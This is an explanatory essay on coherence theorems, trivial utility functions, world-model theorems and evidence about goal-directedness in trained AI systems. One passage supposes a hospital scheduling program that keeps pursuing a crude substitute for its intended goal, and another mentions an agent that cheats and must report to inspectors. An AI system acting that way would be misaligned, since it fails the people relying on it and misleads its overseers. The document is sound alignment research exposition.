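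If one pair of conflicting choices makes P and Q equal, and another makes Q and R equal, then all three are equal. A circle of choices also makes its options equal. In Wentworth's companion essay, a system with a cookie swaps it for a carrot, one with a carrot swaps it for a pizza, and one with a pizza swaps it for a cookie, although each could have kept what it had. The carrot must be worth at least as much as the cookie, the pizza at least as much as the carrot, and the cookie at least as much as the pizza, so all three are worth the same.

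We can find every policy that the theorem excludes by drawing arrows between final states. An arrow goes from P to Q if there is some point from which the policy ends in P although the agent could have ended in Q. For the policy to be optimal, P must be worth at least as much as Q. If we can follow the arrows from any final state to any other, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value, so the theorem excludes it.

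If we can't, some other values will work. We put two final states in the same group if we can travel from each to the other. The arrows between groups never form a circle, since a circle would have merged the groups, so we can number the groups such that every arrow between them points from a higher number to a lower one. If each final state is worth its group's number, the policy is optimal and the values aren't all the same.

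Wentworth also considers requiring the agent to choose at random between equally good options. A system that always makes the same swap then can't be indifferent, so the circle of snacks becomes a contradiction, because the cookie would have to be worth more than itself. Under the toy theorem's rule, the circle shows only that the system doesn't care which snack it ends up with, though it might still care about something else.

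### A robot that stays put

Suppose a robot can move between a kitchen, a hall and a study, each one step from the other two, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends up there even though it could have ended up in the hall or the study, so the kitchen must be worth at least as much to it as either. The same reasoning applies to the hall and the study, so all three rooms must have the same value. If the robot cared which room it ended up in, it would leave at least one of them.

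We can draw this conclusion only if we know what the robot would do in all three rooms. If we only see it start in the kitchen and stay there, we can fully explain its behavior by saying it wants to be in the kitchen. Any single run is optimal for an agent that wants only the state in which that run ended. To apply the theorem to a real system, we would have to start it in many states or know its policy in some other way.

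Policies can also pass the test easily. Suppose the hall has a staircase that would permanently wreck the robot, and the robot never goes near it. Staying put is now optimal if each room is worth 1 and being wrecked is worth 0. The theorem excludes only policies that are indifferent between all final states, and the robot now prefers ending up in any room to being wrecked.

### Policies that are nearly optimal

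Wentworth and Lorell note that the argument doesn't require perfect optimality. Suppose no single choice gives up more than a small amount ε of the final value still achievable. Then choosing A over B implies that V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t) − ε, and choosing B over A implies that V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t) − ε. If the agent makes both choices, the values of A and B therefore differ by at most ε.

These small errors can add up. Suppose a robot starts in the first of 101 rooms along a corridor. The first room is worth 0 and each later room is worth 0.01 more, so the last is worth 1. The robot has 100 steps, enough to reach the last room, but it stays put. It loses only 0.01 on each step, but after 100 steps it has lost the full 1 it could have gained. If we limit only the loss on each step, the theorem therefore allows a lot of waste on long tasks. If we instead limit the total loss to ε, the robot must end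 in a room worth at most ε less than the best one it could have reached. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* mentions both ways of measuring the error.

### Rewards along the way

The theorem requires that the agent earn no reward before the end. If it can earn rewards at every step, Shah's formula makes any policy optimal for some reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) subtracts 1 from every reward in the formula, so that following the policy earns 0 and departing from it earns −1. This also fixes a flaw in Shah's original version. A robot that follows its policy by tipping itself off its bench no longer misses any reward, because the most it could have earned by staying was 0.

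Whether repetitive behavior rules out a utility function depends on what the function assigns value to. Turner and colleagues give an example in which no reward function over states makes alternating between two states uniquely optimal. For a robot that can stay in its room or switch between the kitchen and the hall, the table shows whether each of three policies can be optimal without all the values being equal.

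| What has value | Always stay | Always switch | Go to the hall and stay there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action in each room, at every step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each action, whatever the room, at every step | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each room, at every step | No | No | Yes |
| The final room only | No | No | Yes |

Values for actions alone can explain the two aimless robots but not the one that heads for the hall, because that robot switches in one room and stays in the other. Values for rooms alone can explain only the robot that heads for the hall.

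The last two rows differ if we see only one run. Suppose the robot goes from the kitchen to the hall, back to the kitchen, and then to the hall again. If every visit counts, the two rooms must have the same value, as with the lamp that a machine keeps switching on and off. If only the final room counts, the robot may want to finish in the hall.

Even rewards that depend on both the state and the action can't express every task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". Suppose a robot on a circular track may go clockwise or counterclockwise, as long as it never turns around. If both policies are optimal, then both directions are optimal at every point on the track, so a robot that keeps turning around is optimal too. Rewards could express this task only if the state included the direction in which the robot set off.

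Rewards along the way can also justify any list of values, even one that breaks the rule for working backward. An exchange under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* includes the algebra, in which the reward for moving from S to S′ is the difference between their values, V(S, t) − V(S′, t + 1). In the number game, a player who wrote down 40 as the value of 23 and 55 as the value of 25 could be right if turning 23 into 25 took away 15 points.

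### How much this answers the vacuity objection

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any utility function an incoherent system maximizes must mostly concern things that happen soon. Wentworth added in the comments that such functions usually also concern details physically close to the system. He argued that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to act approximately as if it were maximizing utility over things far away. The comparison with electric fields in empty space was meant to illustrate this. The theorem can also allow rewards at a few intermediate times, provided there are long stretches without any. It constrains the agent's choices during those stretches.

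The theorem counters the claim that utility maximization is always empty. If only the final room counts, we can find that a robot isn't maximizing any utility function except one that gives every room the same value. Shah's recipe no longer works, because it depends on rewarding each twitch as it happens.

However, a system that fails the test may still have long-term goals. A commenter on the companion essay gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also wants to always act honorably. Suppose Bob could finish the year owing either nothing or $5,000. He clears the debt if he can do it honestly, but still owes $5,000 if the only way to clear it is to cheat a friend. Bob cares about getting out of debt, and may have planned all year to pay, but he also cares how he does it. If we look only at his final debt, his choices conflict, and the theorem wrongly implies that he doesn't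 care which amount he owes.

### When paths never merge

The core step of the proof needs two different states that lead to the same pair of options. Another commenter on the toy theorem gave the example of a building with a front door and a side door, where a visitor can reach Prize Room A or Prize Room B from either door. The visitor's policy is to go straight ahead, which leads to A from the front door and to B from the side door. If only the final room counts, this policy is optimal only if the two rooms are worth the same.

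Now suppose the state also records which door the visitor used, so there are four final states instead of two. Let A be worth 2 and B be worth 1, with a bonus of 3 for going straight.

| Entrance | Ending in Prize Room A | Ending in Prize Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 |
| Side door | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Going straight is best from both doors, and the values aren't uniform. The conflict disappears because "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are now different outcomes, so the visitor never faces the same choice twice. If every state contains its own history, no two paths merge and the theorem doesn't constrain behavior.

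The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described the general case in the same thread. Suppose the agent always starts in the same place and the possible paths branch like a tree, so that only one path leads to each final state. Then any path is the one an agent would take if it wanted to reach the final state at its end. We can extend this to a complete policy by starting every final state at zero and subtracting one for each time the path to it departed from the policy. From any point, following the policy adds no further departures and doing anything else adds at least one, so the policy is optimal. This utility function is trivial even though it assigns value only to final states.

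Byrnes was told in reply that he was technically correct. He had already asked whether the real world is such a tree. In principle it might be, because the laws of physics preserve information about the past, so one could restate a wish never to use one's little finger as an extremely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules on January 1, 2050. Byrnes considered this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same result.

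Byrnes gave the example of an agent that cares what a history ledger will contain on a particular future date. It could do whatever it liked for 25 years, then break into the ledger and change the entries. An agent that cared about the history itself would gain nothing by doing this. If nobody could alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that the agent really has preferences about its path, and that the ledger is just a way of building such an agent.

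The break-in is a useful test because caring about a result leads to different behavior there than caring about how it came about. But Byrnes's answer depends heavily on the phrase "as far as anyone can measure", which replaces the exact final state with a coarser description. The theorem doesn't determine which description to use.

### Language models and trees

The usual mathematical description of how a language model writes is one of the tree-shaped environments. The model produces text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as all the tokens so far, and each action adds one more. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes training in the same way, with a reward of zero until the token that ends the response, which matches the theorem's requirement that only the end should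 count. But once two texts diverge, adding tokens can never make them identical, so no paths merge. A commenter on Wentworth's companion essay observed that every language model is therefore coherent in this environment, and found this unsatisfying.

Rafailov and colleagues prove a similar result that covers the randomness in a model's choices. They show that every language model is optimal for some reward function in a common form of the training problem, where the agent receives a bonus for being unpredictable as well as its ordinary reward. A simple case, without the usual penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model, shows why. Suppose a model writes "tea" with probability 0.8 and "coffee" with probability 0.2, and the reward for each word is the logarithm of its probability. An agent that always wrote "tea" would get the higher reward every time but no bonus. Writing "tea"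 80 percent of the time gives the highest average total of reward and bonus. For longer texts, the whole reward can be given at the end, as the logarithm of the probability of the complete text.

The theorem has content again if value depends only on something that different texts can produce, such as the contents of a finished file. Suppose a model could write either of two programs after each of two conversations, and it writes the first program after one and the second after the other. If only the finished program counts, the model must value both equally. But each user may have asked for the program they got. An assistant that reliably does what people ask will look indifferent between the programs unless we include the request in the description of the outcome.

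### When the agent can't see everything

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state at every step, which no real agent does. Wentworth and Lorell say that chance events would be easy to add to their model, but that hiding part of the state "completely destroys the proof". The best action then depends on what the agent believes, so we can no longer assign a value to each earlier state by working backward.

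Suppose the visitor to the two prize rooms wants to find a friend, who is in one of them. One day the visitor hears the friend's voice from A at the front door and chooses A, and on another day hears it from B at the side door and chooses B. An observer who records only doors and rooms would see conflicting choices and conclude that the visitor doesn't care where the visit ends. Adding the friend's location to the state isn't enough if the voice is sometimes a recording, because the visitor's choice then depends on whether the recording is convincing.

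A standard remedy is to treat the agent's beliefs as the state. Two paths then merge only if they leave the agent with the same beliefs, and an observer has to work out what those beliefs are. Ngo's umbrella example showed how much freedom that gives the observer. Wentworth and Lorell would like a theorem that derives the agent's probabilities along with its values, but they don't prove one. They point out that an agent with incomplete information may also change the state just to store information for later, as people do when they leave themselves notes. According to a reply in the comments on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, nobody has yet worked out more realistic versions.

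### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

Classical coherence theorems start with an agent's preferences and derive a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell start with values for final states and ask which policies could maximize them. A commenter who accepted the proof asked Wentworth whether this assumes most of what needs to be proved. The commenter suspected that the theorem doesn't need trades and exploitation only because it skips the step where other arguments need them.

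The charge is partly unfair, because half of the theorem derives values from choices. For any policy that avoids conflicts across all final states, numbering the groups produces values that the policy maximizes. But the theorem assumes that those values belong to final states, and Shah said that this premise needed an argument.

Wentworth answered that he was using utility to express what it means to steer a distant part of the world. He cited another of his essays, which argues that steering part of the world is equivalent to maximizing a utility function over that part, though others in the thread disputed how much this establishes. That essay considers only the thing being steered. The toy theorem adds the system that does the steering and shows that it can succeed or fail at being a long-range maximizer. The commenter accepted this and said they had misunderstood the theorem's purpose.

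On this reading, we can use the theorem to predict how a system will behave if it steers toward a later state, but the theorem is no reason to think that a capable AI system will do so. Wentworth had previously found that reason in training. He argued that people will train AI systems to use certain resources efficiently because they care about those resources and can easily measure their use. In 2024 he still thought this was right, but he preferred to reason about distance in time and space.

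The commenter agreed that a system with long-term plans is much more worrying than one without, but saw a large gap between having preferences about a resource and maximizing it relentlessly. An agent could, the commenter argued, prefer more money to less in many situations and have no preference in others. Wentworth said he talks about utility maximization mainly because it makes various problems easy to illustrate, and that most of those problems would exist without it.

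## Why capable agents need compressed world models, and what this shows about goals

Shah's recipe gives a trivial utility function for every policy, even policies nobody could build. One of Leike's co-authors on the reward-modeling paper objected in a comment under Shah's essay. Real machines have limited memory, so they have to treat many different histories as the same situation, and an agent that can't tell two histories apart can't act on a preference between them. The commenter concluded that real agents would tend to behave as if they cared about something closer to world states. If that is right, physical and engineering limits justify the premise that the toy coherence theorem had to assume.

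### Tables too large to build

Suppose a machine gets one yes-or-no observation at each step and responds with an action. An arbitrary policy can pair any history with any action, so in general we can write it down only as a table with an entry for every history. The number of possible observation sequences doubles with each step. After 300 steps it is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A camera that records one bit per frame at 30 frames per second would reach 300 steps in ten seconds. So almost none of the policies that Shah's recipe covers could exist in a physical machine.

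A real machine keeps a limited record instead. With 20 bits of memory, it has about a million possible internal states. After 21 observations there are twice as many possible histories as states, so the machine must merge at least two histories into the same state, whether or not anyone designed it to. From then on it responds to both in the same way, as long as its later observations match.

The toy theorem has content only where paths merge. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* argued that paths always merge on an agent's map, even if they never do in the world. A tiny disturbance may grow into a measurable difference, but an agent that can't predict the difference can't plan around it. So we can model its choices only with a map where several routes lead to the same place. This gives a reason for Byrnes's phrase "as far as anyone can measure".

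But ruling out gigantic tables still leaves plenty of odd behavior. Shah replied to his commenter that people could still build the twitching robot. The robot ignores its observations, so it needs only one entry per step, not one per history, or 300 bits for 300 steps. A pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose output looks patternless, can replace the list. With 64 bits of memory, such a program can run for up to 2⁶⁴ steps before repeating, which is nearly 600 billion years at one twitch per second.

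Some preferences about history also require little memory. A machine whose preferences depend on whether it has ever lied needs one extra bit, which changes from 0 to 1 at the first lie and stays there. The machine can then distinguish two histories that end with the same money in the same room if it lied in only one of them, even though it records little else about the past.

Shah agreed with the broader point about limited machines, which he took to be an argument about economic efficiency. He was less impressed by an analogy his commenter borrowed from Yudkowsky. It would be hard to build a machine that reasons correctly about all of mathematics but thinks 2 + 2 = 5, and the commenter thought incoherent behavior might be hard to build for similar reasons. Shah expected an AI system's beliefs to be logically coherent wherever the corresponding human beliefs are, but thought this was quite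 different from having a goal.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

An agent with limited memory must discard some information, and what it must keep depends on what it can do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict the results of its actions. They define a world model as an approximation to the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving from one state to another after each action.

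The environment has finitely many states, and its rules never change. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other, so no action is irreversible. Someone gives it a goal, such as reaching the kitchen, visiting several rooms in order, or doing one of two things. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

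An observer can extract the model from an agent's choices. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door ten times, but must first press a left or a right button. It succeeds if it pressed left and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed right and the door opens more than k times. Suppose also that the door opens on 70 percent of pushes. When k is 6, right is the better choice, because the door has a 65 percent chance of opening more than six times. When k is 7, left is better, because the door has a 62 percent chance of opening at most seven times. A robot that chooses well therefore switches from right to left between 6 and 7. An observer who has never seen the door can give the robot this choice for each k, note where it switches, and estimate that the door opens about 70 percent of the time.

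More pushes allow a finer estimate. Mistakes blur it, because a robot loses little by choosing the wrong button when the two are almost equally good. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the sticky door, with P = 0.7, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Goal depth n | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | Half as good as possible (δ = 0.5) | A tenth as good as possible (δ = 0.9) |
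|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Long tasks require an accurate world model even from an agent that does them poorly. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 1,001 must have as accurate a model as a perfect agent on goals of depth 101. By contrast, an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues show that we can learn nothing about the probabilities from it.

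The bound is also loose for rare events. If the door falls off its hinges on one push in a thousand, a perfect agent at depth 101 could be wrong about that probability by 0.0045, more than four times the probability. A capable agent can therefore leave many unlikely events out of its model.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could achieve deeper goals. The agents still failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The method nevertheless recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

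The usual vacuity objection doesn't apply to this theorem. Richens and colleagues note that a classical coherence theorem due to Leonard Savage lets one fit beliefs and a utility function even to a purely random policy, which an agent can follow without having learned anything. Their own theorem doesn't apply to a random policy, because acting at random achieves few goals. They assume no rationality axioms, only that the agent is competent at pursuing goals. The theorem therefore can't show that intelligent systems will have goals in the first place.

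### What an agent may forget

Real agents rarely see the whole state, and they often do well on average while failing at particular tasks. Two papers weaken the assumptions to cover such agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information, using only goals that combine two different sub-goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average over a set of tests.

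Nayebi turns each prediction into a bet. Suppose a robot must bet on whether a door will open, and the chance that it opens is 80 percent. Betting that it will open wins 80 percent of the time and betting against wins 20 percent, so the wrong bet gives up three-quarters of the achievable success. If the robot loses at most 1.5 percent of the achievable success on such bets, it can make the wrong bet at most 2 percent of the time. When the door has a 51 percent chance of opening, always making the wrong bet gives up only about 4 percent. An agent that does well overall must therefore get the clear cases right, but has little reason to learn the close ones.

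The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose the robot faces a closed door. In one history it heard a bolt slide a minute ago, and the door now has a 20 percent chance of opening. In the other it heard nothing, and the chance is 80 percent. If its memory merges the two histories, it has to bet the same way in both, and on average it gives up at least 37.5 percent of what it could achieve. A robot that does better than this must remember something about the bolt.

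This makes the idea of a compressed world model somewhat more precise. A capable agent must distinguish between any histories that call for clearly different predictions on the tests it has to pass. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction its tasks never test. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise advises that a model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose and need not reproduce every detail of reality.

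This dependence can support or weaken the coherence argument. An agent whose tasks concern only where packages end up can forget its route, but one that has to tell inspectors whether it cheated must remember that part of its history.

The theorems also set a minimum on what an agent remembers, but no maximum. Nayebi proves that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests must group histories in the same way, but the proof assumes that neither agent makes distinctions the tests don't require. A real system with spare memory could pass every test and still record details irrelevant to the tests, including some it has preferences about. The lookup-table argument does set a maximum, but it is too high to restrict ordinary behavior much.

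### From prediction to planning

An agent could contain a world model and never use it to plan. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy encodes a model, but they say explicitly that they don't prove anything about what the model is for. *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes informally how selection might lead from having a model to planning with it. If the reward depends on something close to the system's actions, the system may do well enough with a fixed response to what it observes. As the number of causal steps between action and reward grows, the best action depends on more of the things in between. A system that has learned how those things work can look for actions that bring about a chosen result, as a chess player looks for moves that win.

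The same essay also predicts that systems will often settle on the wrong result. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program first learns that shorter waiting times raise its score, and only later learns to predict how many patients survive. By then, its habits for reducing waiting times may work so well that nothing replaces them. What a system values would depend on which concepts its model contained when those values formed, so even a system that plans with an excellent model could be pursuing a crude substitute for the intended goal. But the essay treats search as only one possible way to turn a model into actions, alongside fixed responses and lookup tables, and nobody has shown that systems must end up using search.

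Wentworth has hoped to prove something of this kind. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa described the aim in a comment under one of Wentworth's essays: to show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Kwa noted that Wentworth hadn't yet proved this, and offered $5,000 to anyone who found a precise statement and a full proof first.

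Researchers can also look for planning inside trained systems. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, typically train a simpler program to detect information in a network's internal activity, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. They then alter that activity and check whether the network moves as if the position had changed. Richens and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues (2023) and Bush and colleagues (2025) as evidence that networks may learn to plan even without being given an explicit model.

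These methods address the question that the theorems leave open, because changing a representation and watching the network's choices can reveal whether the network uses it. But it can be unclear whether the information was in the network or in the program that researchers trained to read it. Richens and colleagues add that expecting a network to respond sensibly to changes in its representations comes close to assuming from the start that it has a causal world model.

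### Short policies have short trivial utility functions

The main difficulty with the argument from compression is that a trivial utility function is only slightly longer than the policy it copies. Suppose a robot's policy is a program of 10,000 bits. We can turn it into a trivial utility function by adding instructions that run the program and reward the robot for taking the action the program outputs. If these instructions take 200 bits, the utility function takes 10,200. The same 200 bits would work for any other policy written in the same language.

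Limited memory therefore rules out enormous policies and their enormous utility functions, but every policy that remains still has a short, trivial utility function. These policies include twitching according to a pseudo-random generator and never telling a lie, so compression rules out arbitrary behavior but not behavior without goals.

Description length can still help if we use it to compare explanations. We can say that a goal explains a system's behavior when the goal and a planner, which works out how to achieve it, are together much shorter than a direct description of that behavior. The robot's trivial utility function fails this test because it is 200 bits longer than the policy. Suppose listing another machine's responses takes a million bits, but a goal and planner totaling 3,000 bits reproduce them all. Describing the machine as pursuing that goal saves 997,000 bits.

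*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the idea with examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". At the other extreme, one of the neural networks in DeepMind's AlphaGo plays go at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short.

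### Agents and devices in a small grid

Orseau and colleagues made the comparison exact in a small simulated world, where a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A "device" reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. There are about 10¹⁴ such devices, not counting those that make occasional random errors. An "agent" has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route. Orseau and colleagues gave the two types equal prior probability, then used Bayes' rule to infer which better explained each of the triangle's paths.

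Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that an explanation gives to the observed moves. Lower scores are better, and a score lower by 1 means that this probability is about 2.7 times as high.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
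| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favors an agent by odds of more than 900 to 1. An inefficient route to the blue balloon can also favor an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach and a device that only reacted to walls would have been unlikely to get there. Circling strongly favors a device, even though it maximizes a trivial utility function.

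The random path is closest to Shah's twitching robot. Orseau and colleagues calculate a 92 percent probability that it came from a device, but that figure is high only because they compare just two explanations. Both explanations predict the path poorly. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one-quarter at every step would score 138.6, which is better than either.

The result also depends on which agents the comparison includes. In a further test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. Modeled as an agent with a single fixed goal, it scored 92.1, much worse than the 64.5 it scored as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score for the same moves fell to 30.3, so the triangle now counted as an agent instead of a device.

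So the test can separate goals from trivial utility functions only after someone has listed the possible goals and said how agents pursue them. The balloons serve the same purpose here as the price list did for the shopper. If the listed goals had included circling, the circling triangle might have looked like an agent with an unusual goal.

### Whether the choice of language matters

Wentworth also connects goals with the description length of the world that a system acts on. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021), he shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a particular code. He cited this essay when a reader asked whether the toy theorem assumed its conclusion.

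Suppose a robot gives the kitchen a utility of 3, the hall 2, and the study and the closet 1 each. We can give better rooms shorter names by assigning each room a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. The probabilities are then ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and an efficient code uses 1 bit for the kitchen, 2 for the hall and 3 for each of the others. When the robot moves from the study to the kitchen, its utility rises by 2 and the description of its location shrinks by 2 bits. More generally, for any finite set of outcomes, we can choose a code in which the length of each outcome's description is a constant minus a multiple of its utility.

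The pseudonymous commenter localdeity objected that the compression could be tiny. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the state of the world, and someone hates a quarter of all states, with no pattern to which ones, and likes the rest equally. Specifying one of the acceptable states still takes about 99.6 bits. Such a utility maximizer might do almost nothing we would recognize as steering the world.

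The equivalence holds for any code, which is the more serious problem where the vacuity objection is concerned. The commenter who attributed goals to any system by inventing a suitable encoding was responding to both this essay and the toy theorem. A reply in that thread cited a standard result about programming languages. If two languages can each express every computation, a fixed translator converts programs from one into the other, so the shortest programs for anything in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of the translator. The reply added that a language in which bizarre goals had short descriptions would need an astronomically long translator, which no physical system could implement.

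The original commenter accepted the bound but thought it was too loose to be much use. Suppose the translator is 1,000 bits long, and each extra bit in a goal's description halves the goal's probability. Two people who use different languages could then disagree about a goal's probability by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. If one goal's description is 50 bits shorter than another's in the first person's language, it could easily be longer in the second person's.

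Both commenters have a point, and the size of the saving determines whose matters more. A change of language that adds at most 1,000 bits can't cancel a saving of 997,000 bits, so the choice of language hardly affects the clearest cases, though it could reverse the verdict on a system like the thermostat.

The reply overestimated, though, how many bits it would take to restate a policy based on a moral rule as a preference about the history of the universe, putting the number at something like 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰. For a rule against lying, we can write a function about as long as the rule itself that gives 0 to any history in which the agent lies and 1 to every other.

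If the laws of physics lose no information, a short program could in principle express the rule as a preference about air molecules in 2050, as in Byrnes's example, although this looks much harder. The program would run the laws backward from the state of the world in 2050 and check for lies, which would take an absurdly long time. This preference is so strange because of the amount of computing it needs, which the length of the shortest program doesn't measure.

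Ignoring computing time also creates a problem for comparing explanations. "Run this planner on this goal" is itself a direct description of a policy. If direct descriptions can contain any program, the shortest one can never be much longer than the goal and planner together, and the saving of 997,000 bits disappears. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this problem and avoid it in their experiment by allowing devices to react only to their immediate surroundings.

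They also suggest counting computing time, so that a device description containing a planner is penalized for the time the planner takes to run. This creates the opposite problem, because agent descriptions aren't penalized for their planning, and everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose a handicap for agents, such as counting the length of the utility function twice. The handicap is reasonable, but the theory doesn't determine its size, so a borderline system could count as an agent under one handicap and a device under another.

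### Good planning or perfect failure

Even when a direct description of behavior is much longer than a goal and a planner, we may not know which goal and planner are right. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether preferring simple explanations is enough for an observer who knows a person's complete policy to split it correctly into a reward function and a planner. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes.

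Suppose a robot goes to the kitchen from every room in a building. At least four explanations fit.

- It wants to be in the kitchen and plans well.
- It wants to be anywhere except the kitchen, and always chooses the worst possible action for getting what it wants.
- It wants to take exactly the steps it takes, and at each step does whatever is rewarded immediately.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these steps whatever the reward is.

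The explanation with perfect failure is about as short as the one with good planning, since all it adds is two minus signs, one in front of the goal and one in front of the planner. The last two explanations are never much longer than the shortest one available. To see why, take the shortest pair of planner and reward, and run the planner on the reward to get the policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into a reward for each prescribed step, or into a planner that ignores its reward. The argument requires a programming language in which operations like these are short, which is true of ordinary languages. (One could invent a language that represents the correct explanation by a single 0.)

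For people, the sensible explanation may even be longer than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and biases would have to include the size of this effect and many others, while the explanation that he wants to do exactly what he does needs none of these details. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the sensible account is longer, but they point out that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, which suggests that observers add a lot of their own information to what they see.

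Choosing the wrong split can lead to a large shortfall. If a machine tries to help someone whose planner could be anything, then for any policy the machine adopts, there is a reward function that fits the person's behavior and under which the policy's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

Requiring an explanation of an agent's behavior to be much shorter than a direct description of it rules out explanations that merely copy the policy. It doesn't rule out the explanation that the agent always chooses the worst action for its goal, which is just as short as the explanation that it plans well. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents usually choose one of the best actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and argue that no amount of observed behavior can establish them.

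We often have other grounds for the assumption when we know how a system came about. If developers rewarded the robot for reaching rooms they named, it would be bizarre for training to produce a planner that always fails, combined with a goal that is always the reverse of the request. But this reasoning relies on the robot's history and its developers' practice; simplicity alone gave no reason to prefer the ordinary explanation.

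### A map without a destination

A navigation program can model and plan extensively without a persistent goal. It stores junctions, roads and typical speeds, and omits almost everything else about the city. It treats all the ways of arriving at a junction as equivalent, because the driver's earlier route doesn't affect the best way onward. It searches this compressed model for the fastest route to any address, and searches again if the driver takes a wrong turn. If the driver closes the program halfway to the airport, it does nothing more to get them there.

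If we watched only one trip, the shortest explanation of the car's path might be that something wanted to reach the airport. After a year of trips to hundreds of addresses, saying that the car plans a route to whatever address the driver enters would be far shorter than listing changing desires, and we would see that the goal of reaching the airport came from the driver.

Like the program, the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem have policies that take a goal as an input. Every such agent must contain an accurate world model, but the converse doesn't follow, since a system with an accurate model may only answer questions. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to avoid the safety problems of agents by building passive predictors of this kind. To forecast what a capable system will pursue when nobody has given it a task, we need to know whether anything inside it supplies a goal, and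 we can't infer that from its competence or the size of its memory.

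## Evidence from trained AI systems

Researchers have tested trained language models for consistent preferences, steady behavior over long tasks, and signs of pursuing a goal. The replies to the vacuity objection suggest a rough prediction that if training or reflection removes waste, more capable models should trade ordinary outcomes against one another more consistently than weaker models do. The objection predicts nothing, because a trivial utility function would fit whatever the models did. Results that match the prediction would therefore support the replies without refuting Shah, who never denied that an AI system might be consistent about things like money.

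A model may give consistent answers about which outcomes it prefers, act consistently over a long task or across attempts, and steer toward an outcome when circumstances change. Each of these properties can occur without the others. A person might rank charities the same way in every survey and never give to any of them. Shah's robot makes exactly the same twitches every time it replays its stored list, but it doesn't steer toward any outcome. A thermostat steers a room toward a temperature but can't answer questions.

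### Forced choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the stated choices of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. In each question, they asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. They repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.

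They then fitted a utility function to these frequencies. Because a model's answers vary, the function gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1.0 and a horse 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 0.6 and the denominator is 1, so the model should choose the kayak about 73 percent of the time. If one set of numbers also predicts choices that played no part in the fitting, a single ranking describes the model's answers well.

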